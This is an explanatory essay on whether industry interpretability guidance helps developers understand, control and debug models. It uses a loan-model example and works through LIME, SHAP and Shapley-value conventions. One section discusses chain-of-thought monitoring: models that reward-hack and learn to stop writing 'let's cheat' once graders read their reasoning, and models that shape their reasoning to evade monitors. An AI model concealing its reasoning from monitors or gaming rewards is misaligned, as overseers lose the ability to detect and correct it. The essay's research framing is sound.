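# Industry guidance on AI interpretability: whether guidelines, tools and best practices help developers understand, control and debug models

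## What interpretability guidance is and what it promises

Interpretability is the degree to which people can question, understand and trust an AI system, including the reasons for its outputs. Most modern AI systems are hard to interpret because they are trained on examples. During training, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Since about 2018, technology companies have published guidance, which here includes advice, software and forms, meant to help developers see why these systems behave as they do, change their behaviour and find their faults.

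In its *Responsible AI practices*, a long web page of recommendations for people who build AI products, Google writes that the tech community's collective work on guidelines, best practices and tools is "steadily improving our ability to understand, control, and debug ...". This is a strong claim, and Google gives no measurement with it. Google is claiming both that the guidance produces the improvement and that the improvement is steady. The claim also covers three abilities, and one could improve without the others.

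### Why a trained model is hard to debug

Ordinary software is roughly a series of if-then rules. Suppose a lender's program is meant to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and an applicant complains that it wrongly refused her. A programmer can run the program on her details, check each condition in turn and find the line that produced the refusal, where someone may have typed 4 instead of 40. Google compares this work to chasing a problem through a garden of forking paths. It can be very hard, but a person can generally trace how the program reached its result.

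Now suppose the lender replaces the program with a trained model. The computer combines the applicant's details with learned values called parameters to produce a score. There may be millions of parameters, or billions in a generative system (one that produces text or images). A developer can inspect every calculation and still find no single step that explains the score, because no programmer chose the values for reasons that a colleague could look up. When Google Cloud introduced a product for explaining models, it acknowledged that inspecting a model's structure or weights "often tells you little about a model's behavior".

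Google nonetheless writes that if developers design a system responsibly, they can discover a bug by tracing the learned values back to the training data, or to the model's attention on particular data or features. It also points out, fairly, that traditional software could be obscure too, because it contained "magic numbers" that some now-forgotten programmer had set by intuition. But a developer can change a magic number on one line and observe the effect. Google's page doesn't establish whether anyone can trace a fault through a billion learned values, which is an empirical question.

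A third-party site hosts what appears to be an earlier version of Google's page, titled *Fairness Interpretability Privacy Security*. It has nearly the same sentence about steady improvement, but it describes the "code path" through an AI system as including only millions of parameters, and the passage doesn't mention generative AI. If the copy is accurate, Google carried the claim over from one class of system to a far larger one. If models grow faster than tools improve, developers could understand less and less of what they ship even as the tools get better every year.

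### Three abilities and one loan model

Suppose the lender trained its model on ten years of loans, and that a badly run branch in one district once lent to almost anybody. Many of those borrowers never repaid. The branch has closed, but its records are still in the training data, so the district's postcode predicts default in that data. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label (here, default) but has no real bearing on it. The model learns the pattern and gives a low score to an applicant from the district who has a good income and no debts.

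Understanding the model means being able to predict or explain its outputs. A developer who understands this model can predict that the applicant's score would pass the threshold if her postcode alone changed.

Debugging means finding the cause of a wrong output. Knowing that the postcode matters isn't enough, because the model could rely on it for different reasons that call for different repairs. The reliance could come from the closed branch's records, from a script that read postcodes as quantities, or from a real difference in how loans in that district perform today, in which case the low score may not be a bug.

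Control means changing the behaviour without making the model worse elsewhere. The developer wants the score to stop depending on the postcode and the scores in every other district to stay as accurate as they were.

She can have any one of these abilities without the others. She might understand the model correctly but fail to control it. For example, she deletes the postcode column and retrains, but the new model infers the district from the area code of the applicant's phone number. She might find the bad records but be unable to retrain the model because the lender bought it from a supplier. Google advises developers to ask early on whether they can design a new model or must use an existing one. Or she might add a hand-written rule that sends every applicant from the district to a human loan officer, which more or less works without her learning anything about the model. Google warns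 that quick fixes of this sort, such as blocklists, may not be the best long-term solution.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change that fact. The researchers used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's internal activity and then restores it piece by piece to see which piece brings back the right answer. The tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit, and the researchers could change a fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing identified. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

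A developer with a causal tracing result can't tell beforehand whether it gives her the kind of understanding that shows where to edit the model. This is a problem even though causal tracing may have been a poor kind of understanding, and a better kind might have shown where to edit.

Developers can also control a model without knowing what goes on inside it, by prompting it (changing the instructions it receives) or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which these two techniques often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The paper therefore separates insights, which are findings about a model, from actions, which are decisions that people would not have made without those findings. Orgad and colleagues want an action to beat simple baselines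 like prompting. They also want it to hit its target without degrading the model's other capabilities, which is the loan developer's condition for control.

Whether an explanation gives control also depends on who is using it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that most explanation methods don't clearly define an object of control, the thing a user could change in response. A developer may want to change the model's parameters or training data. A domain expert, such as the lender's head of credit, may want to impose a rule but have no authority to retrain the model. An explanation such as "The postcode lowered this score" is therefore useful to the developer but mostly frustrating to the head of credit.

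### Guidelines, toolkits, templates, and two routes to an explanation

Guidance comes in several forms. A guideline is a written recommendation on how to build, test or explain a system, and Google's page is a collection of them. A toolkit is a published software package for running recommended analyses. Google's *Responsible AI*, a progress post from 2019, describes one called the What-If Tool, which lets users analyse a model without writing code. A documentation template is a form with fixed headings. The standard example is the model card, which states a model's intended use, evaluation and limits. Google compares it to the nutrition label on food. Google also promotes Data Cards, which do the same job for datasets. A data card for the lender's records might mention the closed branch if the person who filled it in knew about it.

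Most of this material supports one of two routes to interpretability. The first is to build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning simple or constrained enough for a person to read directly. One example is a scorecard that adds two points for a steady income and subtracts three for each missed payment. Such models can also be more flexible. *Responsible Development of AI*, an early paper on Google's approach, describes TensorFlow Lattice, a software library for training flexible models in which a developer can require that raising an input never lowers the output. A developer could use this to ensure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

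The second route is to keep the existing model and compute a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour produced after training. A common type is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the output. Google Cloud's AI Explanations works this way. For the applicant in the example, it might return minus 30 points for the postcode and plus 12 for income.

The risk on this second route is that the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that attributes the applicant's rejection to her short job history, when the model relied on her postcode, is unfaithful, though it may well sound more sensible than the truth.

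Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers who study models' internal mechanisms call a method faithful if it highlights features that cause the behaviour, and that they verify this by intervening on the model's components or its inputs. But what this check can show depends on the inputs they use. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model in which one neuron (a single unit of the network) makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, then "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well, though only the first amounts to a bias about professions. Testing on similar data can't distinguish the two readings, so a developer needs sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't.

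The same authors give the main reason to interpret a model rather than only test its outputs. Two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. A loan model that relies on the postcode may score very well on held-out records from the same ten years, because those records contain the same closed branch.

### How companies came to publish it

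Google published its technical practices on 7 June 2018, the same day as its AI Principles (9to5Google, 2018). The Principles followed a protest in which more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a military contract for analysing video footage, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The interpretability advice therefore first appeared as technical guidance accompanying a statement of ethics. Six months later Google described the practices as technical recommendations that it updated every quarter, and by the first anniversary it counted 12 new open-source tools across responsible AI as a whole.

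Other companies acted at about the same time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI products, takes 2018 as the year most technology companies began engaging actively with responsible AI.

Not everyone involved promised deep understanding. In January 2019, Biometric Update reported that Been Kim, a Google researcher, saw interpretability as split into two branches. An academic branch studied how models work, while her own, interpretability for responsible AI, aimed to warn people when an algorithm was creating problems or risk. She placed the What-If Tool and a Microsoft project for detecting bias in the second branch. Such warnings are useful, but they offer developers much less than the ability to understand, control and debug a model.

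Google and Microsoft both still publish guidance, though its emphasis has shifted. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a rebuilt internal standard and new tools for agents, which are systems that use software tools and take actions for a user. Developers can use the new tools to test an agent against their policies, place controls at critical points in its workflow and monitor what it does. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), further training, safety filters and model cards. Most of this guidance helps developers control systems and detect faults, and much less of it would help anyone explain a particular output.

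### What has to hold for the claim to be true

For guidance to improve developers' abilities in the way Google describes, five things have to happen in order, and the loan model could go wrong at any step.

| Link in the chain | How it could break at the lender | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers read the guidance | Nobody on the loan team has seen it | Surveys, interviews, counts of people trained |
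| They follow it | They skip the data review to meet a deadline | Interviews, surveys, public records such as published model cards |
| The recommended method is sound | The tool gives the postcode a tiny share of a score that depends on it | Mathematical theory; tests with planted faults, bugs that researchers insert so that they know the right answer |
| The developer reads the output correctly | She sees the postcode flagged and takes it for a real sign of risk | Experiments with people |
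| The system improves | She removes the postcode and the area code takes its place | Developers' case reports; comparisons of systems with and without the guidance |

Analysis of the documents comes before all of these, since nobody can follow advice too vague to act on.

The companies' own figures mostly concern the first link. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) reports that over 10,000 employees had taken the company's training on the Principles and that more than 78,000 outsiders had taken its course module on fairness. These figures measure attendance, and fairness is related to interpretability but distinct from it. On the second link, Deng and colleagues find that toolkits and guidelines are more widely used than before, but that practitioners still lack versions suited to their products and ways of working.

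The same review gives some idea of how little is known about the later links. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn whether people read and follow advice, but a poor way to learn whether a model got better. The count is not evidence about the third link, because Deng and colleagues left out papers that test a tool without involving practitioners. On the fifth link, Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

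A good result on one link is therefore weaker evidence for Google's claim than it might seem. If each of the five links held four times out of five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five figure is invented, and the links surely aren't independent, since a team that reads the guidance carefully probably also follows it carefully, but the losses still compound from link to link.

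A system can still be good when the chain is broken. The lender's team might catch the postcode problem through ordinary testing, by comparing error rates across districts, without opening an explanation tool. Google's page also recommends ordinary testing, so the guidance might have helped even if the explanations didn't. To tell whether it did, we would need to know what a similar team would have done without the guidance.

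## What the published guidelines ask developers to do

Google's interpretability advice consists of seven recommendations, running from planning a model to testing it. They are specific enough for developers to act on. At the lender whose model gives low scores to applicants from one postcode because of a closed branch's bad loans, the developer could start work on any of the seven immediately. But an auditor would often struggle to find out a year later whether she had done so.

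### Google's seven recommendations

Google's guidance begins with planning. The developer should work out with experts in her field how much interpretability she needs, then ask whether she can inspect or add to the training data and whether she will see the model's internals. She should also ask whether revealing too much would help people abuse the system. Google says a few systems don't need detailed interpretability if there is enough empirical evidence. In practice, she would meet the head of credit and write down the answers. The meeting could save her weeks, because some of the later steps are impossible if a supplier keeps the model's internals secret. But Google doesn't ask her to keep the answers, so the auditor may find no record of them.

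Google also wants developers to treat interpretability as a core part of the user experience. Users who get no clear information about a system may invent their own theories of how it works and then use it badly. Where possible, they should be able to change an input and see how the output changes. For the lender, this might be a form on which a loan officer can alter an applicant's income and see the new score. An auditor can confirm that the form exists by opening the product, but finding out whether it helps officers understand the model would require testing them.

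The advice on designing the model is the most technical. Google recommends the smallest set of inputs and the simplest model that meet the developer's performance goals. It also recommends learning causes rather than correlations where possible, and constraining the model to agree with what experts know. In Google's example, a recommender should prefer the nearer of two otherwise identical coffee shops. To apply this advice, a developer could remove one input at a time, retrain, and see whether accuracy suffers. She could also require that a higher income never lowers a score. An auditor could check that constraint without her help by raising the income on a thousand applications. Any score that fell would reveal a violation, but the test couldn't prove that the constraint always holds.

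Whether a model is the "simplest" that meets the performance goal is much harder to check, because whoever sets the goal decides which models are good enough. A developer who sets it after training can justify nearly any model. The advice about causes is hard even to follow. Google's example is to use height rather than age to decide whether a child can safely ride a roller coaster, but everybody already knows that height is what matters there, and nobody can say as confidently which of the loan developer's columns cause people to default.

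The fourth recommendation is to choose metrics that match the goal. Google gives the example of a fire alarm, which should catch nearly every fire even if it sometimes goes off for burnt toast. Suppose a default costs a lender £10,000 and a good loan earns it £1,000. The lender breaks even when an applicant's probability of default *p* satisfies 10,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. A developer who optimised for plain accuracy would treat the two errors as equally bad and approve anybody below 50%. The calculation is worth doing, and an auditor could check it if the lender wrote down its costs. But the advice has little to do with understanding the model, and Google also gives it, with the same example, in its general practices for all AI systems.

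Only one of the seven recommendations is about examining the trained model, and its single instruction is to analyse the model's sensitivity to different inputs, for different subsets of examples. The developer could do this by changing the postcode on a sample of applications and recording how far each score moves. The subsets, or slices, matter because an average can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose the closed branch's district supplies 2% of applicants, and changing the postcode moves their scores by 40 points and nobody else's at all. The average effect over all applicants is 0.8 points, which she would probably ignore, but she could hardly miss the 40-point effect if she looked at that district separately.

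This is good advice and could well catch the lender's fault. But Google doesn't specify which slices to try, which method to use or how large an effect should worry her. An auditor with access to the model could run the test, but couldn't tell whether she had run it.

Google gives the most guidance on communicating explanations to users, with ten separate points. It says an explanation should suit its reader, suggest what the reader can do about a wrong prediction, and not imply causation where there is none. Where no sound explanation is possible, Google suggests audits or a way for people to contest the decision. A developer might start by drafting the letter that rejected applicants receive and testing it on a few people.

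A developer would soon find two of Google's points in conflict. A letter telling a loan applicant that "paying off your credit card would raise your score" gives her something clear to do, but it makes a causal claim. Paying off the card may raise the model's score without making her any likelier to repay the loan. An auditor with access to the model can check whether the score rises as the letter promises.

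The last step is testing. Google recommends unit tests (tests of each component in isolation), checks for drift in the incoming data, a trusted "gold standard" test set, and safeguards that stop the system from answering when an important input is missing. On Monday the developer could write a unit test for the script that reads postcodes, which would catch the bug if the script treats them as quantities. She could also assemble a few hundred applications with known right answers, but she would have to leave out the closed branch's records or the faulty model would pass. Automated tests leave dated logs, so testing is the easiest of the seven steps for an auditor to verify, and it depends least on understanding the model.

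### A warning, a promise and an older version

Google's ten points on communication include a warning that deserves more prominence. Local explanations, which explain a single output such as one applicant's refusal, may not generalise broadly and may conflict for two examples that look alike. Suppose the developer asks why two applicants on the same street, with nearly the same income and debts, were refused. She gets "postcode" for one and "time in current job" for the other, and Google gives her no rule for choosing between these possible causes.

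Yet earlier on the same page, Google claims that developers can trace a model's values back to training data or features, "resulting in discovery of the bug". This doesn't strictly contradict the warning, because a developer might trace a fault to the data without using local explanations. But none of the seven recommendations explains how to do the tracing. The closest they come is inspecting the data and testing sensitivity, and both require the developer to guess where to look. Until Google describes a procedure, developers have more reason to trust the warning than the claim.

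Google used to open its guidance more cautiously. In a March 2019 copy of the general practices, Google wrote that questions about fairness, interpretability, privacy and security "are far from solved". The current opening has no such sentence. Google still describes fairness as far from solved, but it describes interpretability as an area of ongoing research and development.

The general practices have hardly changed. They have the same six headings and nearly the same wording, including a warning that buying basketball shoes won't make anyone taller, though Google replaced "blacklisting" with "blocklisting". This is surprisingly little change, given that Google promised in the 2019 copy to adapt as it learned more and that language models have since become the industry's main product. Some of the old advice, such as "directly examine your raw data", is as sound as it was in 2019. But nothing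 new in the general practices explains why Google dropped the caveat.

### What other publishers ask for

Some public bodies ask developers for more documentation. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, surveys guidance from governments and international organisations. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development requires an algorithm project to get sign-off at each of three stages before it can proceed. In Singapore, a government agency offers AI Verify, software that takes developers through process checks and technical tests and produces a report. Its 85 testable criteria include explainability. Both processes leave records that an auditor could review. Dubai's government, by contrast, has a questionnaire that converts yes-or-no answers into scores for fairness, accountability and transparency, but nobody audits the answers.

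The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST resembles Google's page more closely. Kaye and Dixon classify it as practical guidance with process steps and self-assessment questions, and they don't list it among the tools that name specific metrics or code. NIST seems to have left these out deliberately. In a passage Kaye and Dixon quote, it warns that risk metrics "can be oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance" and come to be relied on in unexpected ways. Kaye and Dixon also report that some policymakers define interpretability as serving the people a system affects and explainability as serving the technicians who repair it. Google uses one word for both, so a developer who moves between guides could follow one and miss half of what the other covers.

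Companies package their tools and advice differently. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of AI ethics toolkits, lists several from Microsoft. InterpretML provides code, documentation and examples for data scientists who want to explain a model. Harms Modeling, an exercise in which a team considers whom its technology might hurt, is listed separately. Google puts technical and human advice on one page, which makes developers more likely to see both. IBM warns that the metrics and algorithms in AI Fairness 360, its package of fairness measurements, don't capture the full scope of fairness in all situations.

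### Keeping a language model's reasoning readable

Google's recommendations suit a loan model better than a language model. Developers can't choose the smallest set of inputs for a chatbot that accepts any text, and a team that builds on someone else's chatbot can't simplify the underlying model. Researchers at the AI laboratories have begun to give different advice for language models, which concerns the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers.

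In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for protecting monitorability, the degree to which a separate automated system can detect misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought. The paper has some 40 authors, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who were giving their own views rather than their employers'. When models misbehave, their chains of thought often reveal it in phrases such as "Let's hack", so a system that reads them may catch more than one that watches only the model's actions.

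The architecture of nearly all frontier models gives a reason to expect it to work on hard problems. They are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a token (a word or part of one). They can't send an intermediate result from a late layer back to an early one, except by writing it out as a token and reading it in again. So a calculation with enough sequential steps has to pass through the written text. On easier problems the model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and this habit can change.

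Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of a model's reasoning must appear in its chain of thought. People may not be able to read that text, and a short malicious step might happen inside the model's layers without being written out. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

They ask frontier developers for three things:

- develop good evaluations of monitorability;
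- publish the results in system cards, the long reports that companies release with new models;
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. They accept that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large gain in alignment. They also decline to recommend showing chains of thought to users, whereas Google advises treating interpretability as part of the user experience. Once users can see the text, a company has a reason to train the model to make it look respectable, and the text may then no longer reveal much.

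Developers could start measuring chain-of-thought monitorability right away. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supplies a prompt that any capable language model can use to score chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning that the answer needs). The method takes little effort, but the scores are proxies, because a fluent and complete argument could still differ from the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also introduces a set of evaluations and examines how monitorability changes with more reasoning and more training. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

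The request to publish is the easiest for outsiders to check, and OpenAI has at least partly met it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to include a score for controllability, which is how well a model can deliberately shape its chain of thought. The researchers gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Scores across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't avoid a word when asked probably can't easily disguise a plan. But the score is evidence about only one threat to monitorability, since a model that never needed to write the plan down would also score low.

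The guidelines' most concrete advice is that developers should not let graders read a model's chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a reward, and the developer may use another language model, the grader, to score the attempt. If the grader can read the chain of thought, a model that writes "let's cheat" and then cheats will lose reward. One way for the model to avoid that loss is to keep cheating but stop writing the sentence.

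*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI accidentally broke this rule by giving graders access to the chains of thought in some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

This rule is clearer than most guidance, yet a company with every reason to follow it broke it for a time. An outsider with only the finished model probably couldn't have discovered the lapse. Even perfect compliance wouldn't be enough, because training can also affect the chain of thought indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too.

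### What researchers found when they read the guidance

Several researchers have analysed large sets of these documents. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, three researchers searched in May and June 2021, using the references of earlier surveys and Google searches that a practitioner might try, such as "AI ethics toolkit". They found 57 candidates and excluded 30, for reasons that included little sign of use, a focus on the classroom and a lack of specific guidance. Technology companies helped produce 16 of the remaining 27. The sample includes several interpretability tools, such as InterpretML, the What-If Tool and LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions.

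The researchers coded each toolkit for its source, audience, purpose and form, then looked for themes in how it described the work of ethics. They found that many toolkits call for involving a wide range of people, including those whom a system might harm, but mostly provide technical tasks for individual developers and data scientists. Google describes model cards as being for "everyone", for instance, but the researchers found no guidance with them on how to identify or engage the outsiders who might read one. The toolkits also tend to be written as if a developer who spots a problem can act on it. But if the loan developer found the postcode fault the day before launch, a manager might insist on launching anyway. Only one of the 27 toolkits had resources to help workers organise for more power over such decisions.

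The study is a close reading of a varied sample, and its counts don't describe toolkits in general. In the second round, each researcher read a third of the toolkits, so the themes depend partly on one person's reading of each toolkit. The researchers acknowledge that they set out to find gaps between companies' rhetoric and practice. But their complaint about missing instructions has some independent support. They cite an analysis of 77 toolkits by Crockett and colleagues, which found that many lacked the instructions or training that would help people adopt them.

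*The ethico-politics of design toolkits* is more critical, concluding that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly, which limits how much they can change. It favours alternatives that draw on feminist theory and critical design, whose creators reject the idea of ethics as a box-ticking exercise for engineers. The paper reviews earlier surveys, so it shouldn't count as a new sample. Its criticism also applies to some interpretability questions more than others. A technical tool may be just what the developer needs to check whether the loan score depends on the postcode, but no sensitivity test can settle whether the lender ought to use postcodes at all.

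Kaye and Dixon looked for a different fault, guidance that is specific but wrong. Of the 18 government and international tools they examined in detail, seven (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised. Two of these, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods. The third is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In their table, six of the seven tools involve LIME, SHAP or the closely related Shapley values. The seventh, from the US Government Accountability Office, is listed only because it mentions IBM's AI Fairness 360.

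The 39% figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts a passing mention the same as a built-in tool. Singapore's monetary authority is on the list, although one of its documents cautions that LIME and SHAP may themselves introduce bias. The OECD's catalogue counts as one tool, though it has 15 entries with the criticised methods. A method that misleads people in some uses may also be adequate in others. Still, the survey shows that public bodies pass on methods whose weaknesses researchers have already published, often with little indication of when to avoid them. Some of the software comes from the companies, including packages from IBM and Microsoft in the OECD's catalogue.

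### Whether the advice has to be so general

A defender of Google's page could reply that only general advice is useful in many settings. Developers at a hospital, a bank and a music service can all use "analyse the model's sensitivity to different inputs", but none of them could use instructions written for another's data. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* supports part of this argument. Toolkit makers design their toolkits to be portable, which helps people adopt them in many settings. But each user then has to translate the advice back into their own situation, and the technical staff whom most toolkits address may not have the training to do it.

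The four-fifths rule is a better argument for vague guidance than portability is. The rule is specific, with a number anyone can compute, and programmers have built it into fairness software used outside American hiring. Kaye and Dixon cite legal experts who warn against relying on it alone even within American hiring. A vague instruction to choose a suitable metric would have done less damage. Similarly, if Google had told every developer in 2019 to run one particular attribution method and trust the largest number, its page would be easier to follow but probably worse.

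General advice can still leave evidence that somebody followed it. "Write down your performance goal before training, and record the simplest model you tried" would apply to the hospital, the bank and the music service, and an auditor could ask any of them for the record. New Zealand's approval gates work for any algorithm, and the request that laboratories publish monitorability results works for any model. Google could add a similarly checkable line to each of its seven recommendations without narrowing where they apply.

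## How the tools for conventional models work and what theory proves about them

Google advises developers to analyse a model's sensitivity to its inputs but doesn't name a method. The common toolkits offer several methods, and two of them can explain the same loan decision differently even when both work as designed. A developer therefore needs to know what a method computes before she acts on its results.

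| Toolkit | Origin | Main methods | Updates as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | University of Washington | Shapley values | Regular |
| LIME | University of Washington | Local linear fits | Largely dormant |
| InterpretML | Microsoft | Generalised additive models, plus versions of SHAP and LIME | Regular |
| Captum | Meta | Integrated gradients and related methods for neural networks | Regular |
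| What-If Tool | Google | Edited inputs, counterfactuals, slices | Largely dormant |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Microsoft | Error analysis by slice, counterfactuals, attributions | Occasional |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | Readable rule sets, typical examples, plus versions of SHAP and LIME | Occasional |

A dormant package can still be useful, because the method inside it hasn't changed and newer toolkits often include it. The main risk is that it stops working with current versions of other software.

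### Additive models

The easiest model to explain is one that a developer can plot. In a generalised additive model, each feature makes its own contribution and the score is the sum:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

InterpretML's main model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, builds each $f_j$ from many small decision trees, each using one feature. The developer gets a graph for every feature. At the lender, the postcode graph would show a sharp drop at the closed branch's district, and she could flatten the drop by hand.

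But a purely additive model can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low, so she may have to add terms for particular pairs of features. Features can also be correlated. If an applicant's area code identifies the district just as well as the postcode does, training can divide the drop between the two graphs almost arbitrarily, so flattening the postcode graph might remove only half of the fault.

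### LIME's local linear fit

LIME is meant for models that nobody can plot. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour nearby. For one refused applicant, the software works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of her application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. Run the lender's model on every copy and record the scores.
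3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted scores and report its coefficients.

LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how far $g$ disagrees with the real model $f$ on the copies, using the distance weights $\pi_x$. The second term penalises complexity, such as the number of features $g$ uses.

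The choice of distance can change the explanation. Suppose the model approves anyone who earns at least £30,000, and the applicant earns £29,000. If every copy has an income within £500 of hers, none crosses the threshold and income gets a coefficient of zero. If the copies' incomes range up to £10,000 either way, income gets a large positive coefficient. Both fits are correct for their neighbourhoods, but only the second would show her that a small raise could get her the loan.

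LIME also samples the copies randomly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A developer should probably run LIME with several random seeds and several distances before trusting a coefficient.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the change in the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $F$ be the set of all features. The credit for feature $i$ is

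$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction weights each change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 0.20 chance of approval with no features known, 0.50 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.80 with both. Adding income first raises the output by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. Adding it after debt raises the output by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. Income's credit is the average of these two gains, 0.40. Debt raises the output by 0.10 when added first and by 0.30 when added second, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits sum to 0.60, the total change from 0.20 to 0.80.

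Income's credit of 0.40 doesn't match the effect of any change the developer could make to this application. Removing income, for example, would lower the output by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30. The two features add 0.30 and 0.10 separately, and another 0.20 only when both are known. Shapley values split that extra 0.20 evenly, and the final credits don't show that the features interact.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so the software has to approximate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that a linear regression with the right weights recovers the Shapley values. Like LIME, the paper's Kernel SHAP method samples subsets, runs the model and fits a line, but it uses weights derived from a theorem rather than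 chosen by rule of thumb.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties:

- The credits sum to the difference between the model's output and its starting value (local accuracy).
- A feature that is missing from the input gets no credit (missingness).
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit doesn't fall (consistency).

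These properties are advantages over LIME, whose usual settings can violate the first and the third, so its credits may not add up to the score. But the theorem takes the values of $v$ as given. In the loan example, it guarantees a fair division of 0.60 but doesn't settle what it means to give the model an applicant's income and not her debts.

### Filling in the absent features

Most models can't process an application with missing values, so the software has to fill them in. The *interventional* convention draws values from the whole population, ignoring the known features. The *conditional* convention uses only values that are plausible given the known features. If the known feature is a Leeds postcode, the interventional convention may fill in a London area code, but the conditional one won't.

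For example, suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model never uses. Both equal 1 for this applicant and average 0 in the population.

| Features known | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credits for ($x_1$, $x_2$)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

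The conventions differ only in the third row. There, $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is a copy of it, so the conditional convention fills in $x_1 = 1$. The interventional convention fills in the average of $x_1$, which is 0, regardless of $x_2$. The same Shapley formula then applies to both columns.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an example like this to argue that the conditional convention is wrong because it credits a feature that the model doesn't use. They explain that this doesn't violate the Shapley axiom that an irrelevant player gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the game $v$ and not to the model. In the conditional game, $x_2$ does change the result.

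Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that each convention suits a different purpose, and I think the loan model bears them out.<br>

The retrained model uses the area code in place of the deleted postcode. A developer who wants to know which input the model uses, so that she can change it, needs the interventional convention, which gives the area code all the credit and the postcode none. If she wants to know whether the score still carries information about the district, she needs the conditional convention, which gives the deleted postcode credit and so exposes the proxy.

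Chen and colleagues demonstrated the second use on US health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years and left out body mass index. Its conditional value was still nonzero, because body mass index correlates with features the model used. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

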